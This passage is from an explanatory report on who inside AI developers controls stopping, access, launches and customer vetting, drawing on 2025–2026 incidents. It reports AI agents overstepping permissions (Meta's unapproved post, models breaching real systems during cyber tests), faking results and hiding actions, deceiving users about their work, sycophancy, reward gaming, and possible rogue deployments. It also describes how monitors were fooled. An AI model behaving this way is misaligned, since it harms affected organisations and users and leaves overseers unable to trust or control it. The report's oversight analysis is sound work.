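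The evidence was so loose that it left a lot of room for judgement. The rud.is post notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had "saturated", meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to measure further progress. METR had the same difficulty with its estimate for October 2026. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Brinsa reports that METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. In its review, METR called a crossing of the threshold "plausible", while Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

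**Anthropic's response.** Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its frontier safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine precisely. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. Still, someone who read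 only the filing would get a very different impression from someone who read only the earlier statement.

METR had also objected to the February report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. By May, METR expected the company to change the public text. For the autumn assessment, Anthropic gave METR internal measurements and interviews with researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the risk that the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions leave the public to choose between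 Anthropic's judgement and METR's without being able to see the evidence behind either.

### Should researchers be able to stop a run?

Researchers can usually recommend stopping a run, and some have resigned over safety, but neither step halts it. The main argument for giving them the authority to stop a run is that waiting for someone else to decide takes time. The researcher watching a run may be the only person who has seen a problem, and the model can keep acting while a memo goes to a vice-president. A release decision comes too late to prevent that, and the company may never release the model.

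Critics of this idea argue that researchers are too invested in their own runs. Someone who has spent a year preparing a model, and whose reputation and pay depend on it, will be tempted to find an innocent explanation for a strange result. People close to the work can also misjudge what they see. The OpenAI engineers saw the strange traffic in May without grasping what it meant. At Anthropic, staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's rate of progress at about twice its earlier level. Those figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it suggests that researchers' impressions of their own work are a poor guide to what is happening across the company.

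The critics are probably right about the bias, but it would lead researchers to stop too few runs. Giving stop authority to a researcher who is unwilling to halt her own run does no more harm than withholding it. The objection is a better argument against making researchers the only people who can stop a run, or letting them decide when to restart it.

A developer could let any researcher working on a run pause it for 24 hours without permission. Someone outside the project, such as the chief risk officer, would decide whether to resume it and could also stop a run that the researchers wanted to continue. Pauses would cost money because chips would sit idle, sometimes for false alarms. One reason to limit this power to people working on the run is that another team might be too quick to see danger in it if they wanted the chips. Whoever decides on the restart would also need to see the transcripts,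 not just a summary, because the researcher who most wants to resume may have written the summary.

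## Infrastructure and security engineers: access, monitoring and shutdown

Infrastructure and security engineers build the controls that researchers need to pause a run, and they store the transcripts that reviewers need to read. Much of their work resembles routine maintenance at any software company, where the aim is to prevent outages, save storage and spare colleagues from waiting for permission. At an AI developer, the same work also determines how far a misbehaving model can get and how soon anyone notices.

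### Access, connections and logs

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so engineers have to decide which people and programs can access the weights. They can grant standing access, which is always on, or make people request access each time. Standing access lets an engineer fix a crash at night without waking anyone for permission, but it also lets a thief who has stolen that engineer's password get to the weights without anyone's approval.

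Engineers also decide what the company's computers can connect to. If connections are open by default, nobody has a reason to notice one that serves no purpose. When engineers block outgoing traffic by default, anyone who needs a connection has to ask for it, so at least one other person knows about it. But programs then fail whenever they try to fetch something from outside, and researchers lose time.

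In April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to tighten these settings. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

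Logs, the records of what people and programs did, take up storage and can contain private information, so engineers often have ordinary reasons to keep fewer of them. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety filters seems to have come from a routine setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an on-off setting meant for internal use turned off the filters on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those checks could not have kept out people seeking bioweapons.

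The same flag also turned off the record of suspicious exchanges, so anyone looking for one later would have to search the raw transcripts. There may be a good reason to stop blocking answers for people whose job is to judge them, but it is harder to think of a reason to discard the warnings.

### Alerts and the people who receive them

No engineer can read all the logs, so software scans them and pages whoever is on call when it finds something suspicious. Engineers decide what triggers an alert, who receives it and what that person can do about it. If an alarm goes off too often, people learn to ignore it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

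The person on call can also investigate an alert properly and still misjudge it. On-call staff at OpenAI did this before the Hugging Face intrusion, when they traced a June 27 alert to misbehaving agents and let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Engineers who must be certain before they interrupt expensive work will probably let most of it continue.

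Monitoring software can fail too. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for models at the time to beat.

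### Who could change Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. An engineer can change it in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change reaches every user at once. Being able to edit the prompt is therefore close to being able to release a new product, even though an edit can look like a minor change to the text.

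Elon Musk's company xAI had three failures of this kind in 2025 with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee hadn't asked anyone to confirm the change and that code reviewers had missed it. He also said that the employee hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, which seems beside the point, because a review process should work even for new employees who haven't.

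xAI reversed the change once users had pointed it out, but something similar happened three months later. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered the prompt so that Grok gave a set response on a political topic. Users who had asked about unrelated subjects received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, in which xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that someone had got around its existing review of prompt changes. It did not say who, or how. Presumably the review was a rule that employees were supposed to follow, and the software still let them publish a change without it.

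xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could inspect them, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

In July, the problem had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. on the 7th, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, and the update brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that these instructions made Grok echo extremist posts. That doesn't fully account for the Nazi references that Engadget says Grok sometimes made without any prompting.

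The measures xAI announced in May mostly addressed people who edited the prompt, but in July the instructions changed because of an update elsewhere in the code. A reviewer could have approved that update as ordinary maintenance without realising that it changed what the model was told to do. It would be safer to require approval for any change to the full text that reaches the model, whatever causes it. Engineers could automate much of this by comparing the text before and after each update.

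### Stopping a live system

The July update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, at least three hours earlier, and started removing instructions a few at a time to find the cause. xAI could have switched the bot off before investigating. But the first bad replies may have looked like isolated mistakes, and shutting down a chatbot after every offensive answer would keep it offline most of the time.

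xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) counts humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model as a risk. In July 2025, xAI's staff still had that ability but took hours to use it. A drill might have exposed the delay beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact".

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In July it halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found a serious problem with them, and it later paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. These stops show that the company will accept some delay, but it hasn't published who can order a stop or how quickly. Other developers are often vague about this too. The Future of Life Institute's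 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including Anthropic and xAI, sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

A person may be too slow to stop an agent, which can take thousands of actions overnight. Anthropic now has software that detects when a model under test tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses during training to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. A false alarm during testing wastes only one test run, but automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a system that a hospital relies on, where a false alarm could hurt someone.

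All of this assumes that engineers can still stop an agent that is trying to keep running. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that their agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date.

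### The data exposure at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong, and an engineer who acted on it gave other engineers access to sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

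A Meta spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the incident by checking further. This is partly fair, because the engineer did make the change. But the agent also acted, by posting the answer without permission. If it had shown someone a draft first, that person might have spotted the mistake.

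METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes how these agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, faked results and tried to hide what they had done. METR collected the cases from public reports, private disclosures by companies and its own tests, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. But METR did find that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished.

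### Who answers for an agent's action?

At least three people could plausibly be held responsible for what an agent does: the person who started it, the head of the team that deployed it, and the owner of the system it affected.

The person who started the agent chose the task and is often the only one watching. But at Meta, the employee who asked for an analysis had no obvious reason to expect a public post. It would be unfair to hold someone accountable for permissions they didn't set and may not have known about.

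The team that deployed the agent set those permissions, or at least could have. It decided whether the agent could post without approval, so it should be held responsible when the agent did. This responsibility matters more when an agent can make changes directly. Landymore reports that Amazon's in-house coding tool caused at least two outages at its cloud business in 2025 by making faulty changes, one of which deleted an entire coding environment. In a case like that, the company can't blame an engineer for failing to double-check the tool's advice.

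The owner of the affected system controls how much damage any one change can do. A human colleague could have given the Meta engineer the same bad advice, and requiring a second approval for changes to data access might have prevented the exposure whoever gave the advice. After another access failure, Meta in June suspended a programme that recorded employees' activity to train AI models. *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a security lapse that exposed keystrokes, conversations and performance data to all staff. Two incidents are limited evidence, but they suggest that Meta's access controls needed attention regardless of what its agents were doing.

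Dividing responsibility among three people can avoid the problem of many hands if each answers for a separate control that he or she can change: the task, the agent's permissions, or the safeguards on the system. If all three answer for "the incident", the division probably recreates the problem. Forgotten agents, which keep running after their owners have moved on, would still be a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a named person for every standing instruction that an agent carries out. When that person leaves, the company would have to reassign the instruction or switch the agent off.

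### The open connection at Anthropic's test supplier

Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign when it runs on another company's machines. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. An outside supplier, Irregular, had built some of the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

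Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The company started searching for such incidents on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and told the supplier and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

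Anthropic had searched for the relevant transcripts with an AI agent, which overlooked a set from machines that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, from far more than its cybersecurity tests, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a legal duty to report an incident begins only once the company knows about it. Anthropic took seven months to learn about the January case, and could do so only because it had kept the transcripts.

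Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised that view in September, and now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. One model stopped when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the most worrying incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. METR's confidence in monitors that can read a model's reasoning therefore needs some qualification. Anthropic's live blocking software, by contrast, caught this behaviour reliably.

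Even so, none of the four incidents would have happened on a sealed network, as Anthropic acknowledges. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic wrote the instructions and ran the models without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, neither of which knew the network was open. Either could have found the connection by checking the network or reading the transcripts more carefully.

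Anthropic also wrote that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they took place in a supplier's environment. That is true in a narrow sense, but its engineers had protected Anthropic's own computers from the models far better than everyone else's, and the company's hardening effort in April had overlooked tests, especially suppliers' tests.

Anthropic was in the best position to own this boundary. It chose to run unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it could halt every test at once, as it did on July 23. In a RACI matrix, Irregular should be responsible for sealing the network, and a named person at Anthropic should be accountable for making sure it is sealed. Anthropic came close to accepting this when it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The argument for putting more of the burden on the vendor is that it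 may serve several developers and can fix a fault for all of them, while one developer might fix it only for itself. The Next Web connects the case to breaches at three AI labs that involved a single vendor.

Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. Testers should block internet access by default and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. They should also confirm that the task is possible, since an agent that can't finish a task will often look for another way to do it. They should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. A monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

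The practices also say that the network configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but not whether the supplier or Anthropic should verify it, so each could again assume that the other has done so. An engineer from either company could have caught the original mistake by trying to open a public web page from the test machine, which would probably have taken a few minutes.

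## Product managers: launches, defaults and success measures

Product managers decide when customers get a model, which customers get it and how it behaves for people who never change the settings. They also choose how to measure success. These choices determine how much time testers have and how many people a fault will reach, even though they look commercial. Executives sometimes make the biggest ones themselves.

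If a launch date is fixed, any delay in training shortens the time for testing. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before it launched in May 2024. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said that the team preparing for severe risks had the full support of top executives. A tester who finds a problem on the eighth of nine days will struggle to get it fixed before launch, though nine days isn't necessarily too short. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

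Default settings matter because many people never change them. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 stricter defaults on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. The teen version also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that the company could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to. The criticism is partly unfair, because adults have good reasons to discuss violence or sex with fewer restrictions. There seems to be less reason to give adults, by default, a chatbot that hints at having feelings for them.

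An age limit also depends on the company guessing ages correctly. OpenAI applies the teen settings to users it identifies as teenagers, so a 14-year-old it mistakes for an adult gets the adult version. Even the teenagers it identifies may get less protection than it promised. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that its guardrails did not work as OpenAI had said they would.

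### New release or minor update?

Someone also has to decide whether a change counts as a new release or a minor update, and the answer affects which safety checks it gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company was using in spring 2025:

| Check | Which models or launches got it |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | All candidates for release |
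| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts ("vibe checks") | All candidates for release |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | All candidates for release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Candidates that looked like an improvement |
| Tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | "Potentially frontier" models |
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Frontier models and risky new kinds of product |
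| Public report on safety testing | "Big new launches" |

OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether a model is "potentially frontier" or a launch is "big". Its frontier safety policy had a similar filter. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported in an article about GPT-4.1 that the policy focused on new or updated deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards didn't already cover. OpenAI had recently revised the policy and left out abuses involving persuasion.

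This sorting is sensible. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and late April 2025, and a full bioweapons test for each change of tone would have wasted scarce experts' time. But the sorting is based mainly on a model's capabilities, and a change that adds no capabilities can still alter how the model treats people. xAI's edits to Grok's instructions, for example, didn't involve a new model. The sorting also gives product managers an incentive to describe a change as small, because they can then launch it sooner.

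### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up reward probably made the problem worse.

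Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet turned that work into a check that an update had to pass.

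OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It attributes the decision only to "we", so the public can't tell whether a product manager, an executive or a committee made the final decision, or whether the testers could have taken their concern any higher.

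The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained, and some of ChatGPT's replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

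OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised to let them choose from several. That would help people who find flattery irritating, but those who enjoy it could choose the most flattering personality. The first explanation didn't mention the expert testers. In the second, published on May 2, OpenAI disclosed that they had doubts and that it had launched anyway.

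### Why the good numbers won

The trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would also do well in the trial. A trial with more users would have given a more precise result but been no better at detecting flattery.

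A small trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose 50,000 people try an update that seriously harms one user in 100,000. The trial would more likely than not include no victims, but releasing the update to 500 million users would seriously harm about 5,000 of them. Even if the trial did include a victim, that person might have given the harmful answer a thumbs-up.

The testers' concern was also at a disadvantage because it was vague. A product manager can put a rise in user preference on a slide, but nobody can tell from "it feels slightly off" how bad the problem is, how many people it affects or what would fix it. The downside of a delay is obvious, so even careful people may give the preference figure more weight than the testers' concern.

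Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was to whoever approved the launch. Experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say how often their hunches are right. A company could find out by having testers write down their doubts before each launch and checking them a month later. A tester whose vague doubts usually proved correct would then have numbers to support them too.

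OpenAI changed its launch rules after the episode. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes and their known limitations, writing that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". These rules give testers' opinions more weight, but OpenAI didn't name a person who could block a launch based on those opinions.

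A later decision suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop a release. Before the April update, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, not to block launches. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The Hugging Face intrusion that summer had given OpenAI a much stronger reason to worry about models that exceed their permissions, so the 2025 rules may not explain the cancellation.

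### Microsoft's test in India

An older dispute concerns whether a product team released a model to the public without a review it was supposed to get. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product.

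In June 2024, the NZ Herald carried a New York Times report on Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI as a governance researcher. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, he said. He had been told that Microsoft didn't get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

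Microsoft disputed this at the time. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. In its statement for the same article, OpenAI didn't mention India. It said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

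Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but a later one contradicts Microsoft's denial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't tell the board. If Hagey is right, the word "test" may have been part of the problem, because a product manager could see a trial in one country as preparation for a release, while users had every reason to think they were using an ordinary search engine.

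### The dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, as The American Bazaar reported. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, spoke out against this "adult mode", according to TechSpot. Some other staff and members of a council that advises the company on well-being also objected.

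OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

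By September 2026, OpenAI had also postponed the adult-content feature her opponents wanted several times and had no launch date for it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The plan depended on a reliable way to verify ages and keep children out. Altman had announced the feature before OpenAI was ready to launch it. This probably made objecting harder, because anyone who wanted to stop the feature had to argue against a promise the chief executive had made in public.

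### Frequent releases and the people who test them

Many product managers prefer to release small changes often and fix what goes wrong. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", the Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023, shortly after the new Bing launched. The GPT-4o episode partly supports him. Within two days of the full rollout, OpenAI had found a problem that its tests, trial and experts had failed to establish. It also realised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could hardly have discovered in a lab. Small changes are also easier to trace and reverse, although OpenAI lost some of that advantage in April 2025 by combining several changes in one update.

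The main objection is that users suffer the consequences when a product fails. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mehdi and argues that companies should keep planned products in the lab until they are fully tested and safe, and withdraw any whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce. Early trials don't guarantee caution either. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, Microsoft had apparently tried its chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022, so it already knew about some of the odd behaviour when it launched.

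No developer could meet a standard of "fully tested", because people will always use a chatbot in ways testers didn't think of. The complaint about users is harder to answer, because nobody asked ChatGPT's users whether they wanted to try a new personality that weekend, and most couldn't have known it had changed. Restoring the old version on Monday would not have helped someone in a crisis who had already acted on the new version's encouragement on Saturday.

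A company can release changes often without giving each one to everybody at once. OpenAI rolled out the update in about a day and then spent two days watching how people used it. If only 1% of users had had the update during those two days, about 5 million people a week would have been exposed instead of 500 million. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem, since fewer people would have complained, and staff would have had to read conversations instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

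## Sales, policy and legal staff: customers, usage rules and reports to authorities

Product managers decide what most customers get, and sales and partnership staff deal with customers who want something else. A bank might ask for a model with fewer restrictions, a promise that the developer won't store its data, or permission for something the usage policy forbids. A salesperson probably can't grant such a request alone, but hears it first and describes the bank to everyone who has to judge the request. The salesperson may also have suggested that it will be approved before anyone in policy or security knows about it.

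### Who gets Claude Mythos 5.2

Some developers give selected customers a model that they won't give to everyone. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2 but blocks less work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most cybersecurity work because criminals could use the same help, and that the company loosens the safeguards for people it has checked.

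Applicants choose among three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for customers, describes in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking for flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
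| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

The security firm in the RACI example, which wanted a filter switched off, would apply for Red Team Access. It could qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use the model for clients, the firm needs a second approval and must name the company officer who signs off. These checks are much stricter than asking whether a customer seems respectable, though a criminal could meet some of them by registering a company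 and waiting a year.

Anthropic's guide doesn't specify which team reads the applications or whether that team can refuse a customer an executive wants. The company shares the vetting for the top tier with the US government. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for organisations that secure critical software, will move into this tier.

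Biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic also developed with the government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Officials can presumably check things a company can't, such as whether intelligence agencies know of an applicant. Their involvement may also put foreign applicants at a disadvantage. At launch, Anthropic offered the previous version, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

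OpenAI runs comparable schemes for biology. For one, it asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Another, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

Software can enforce some conditions of access. If a Red Team customer exceeds its limit of 75 users, for example, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the number falls. For other conditions, the developer relies on customers' statements. Applicants attest that they run background checks on staff, and in-house teams confirm that somebody with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A filter could not easily distinguish an approved attack on a hospital's network from an unapproved one, so somebody would have to read the logs and perhaps phone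 the hospital.

### Sales targets and refusal

A salesperson loses the sale immediately if reviewers refuse a customer, but if they accept a dangerous one, any harm comes months later and probably won't count against the salesperson. Anyone paid according to revenue, however honest, therefore has a reason to describe a doubtful applicant generously and to press the reviewers for a quick answer. Banks had a similar problem with traders' pay.

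Refusing too many customers also does harm. Claims Journal reports that Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used an earlier Mythos model to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the firm thinks would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from companies that sell or use the model, but a reviewer who rejected every doubtful applicant would still leave some real flaws unfixed, so a salesperson who argues for approval will sometimes be right.

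Anthropic discloses quite a lot about the process in its guide, including the evidence applicants need, the seven-day wait before rejected applicants can reapply, and its right to withdraw access at any time. The guide doesn't cover how the company pays its sales staff or what share of applicants it rejects. The rejection rate would be easy to publish and would give outsiders some idea of whether reviewers ever turn down customers the sales team wants.

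A developer could also change salespeople's incentives. The EU Code of Practice calls for pay that discourages excessive risk-taking. For restricted models, a company could pay the same bonus whether reviewers accept or refuse the customer, or hold back the commission for a year and cancel it if the customer misuses the model. Salespeople would probably dislike both options, and the second would punish some whom customers had deceived.

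### Whether the developer can see what a customer does

Contracts also determine how much the developer can monitor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers want "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps none of their data. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded these customers from reduced cyber safeguards and referred them to their sales representative for more information. Under the current rules, a customer with an exemption can have both reduced safeguards and zero retention for its internal work.

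The guide tells customers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, to ask their account team about an exemption. Customers who want less monitoring therefore start by talking to sales staff, whose job is to keep them happy, though the account team may only pass the request to somebody else.

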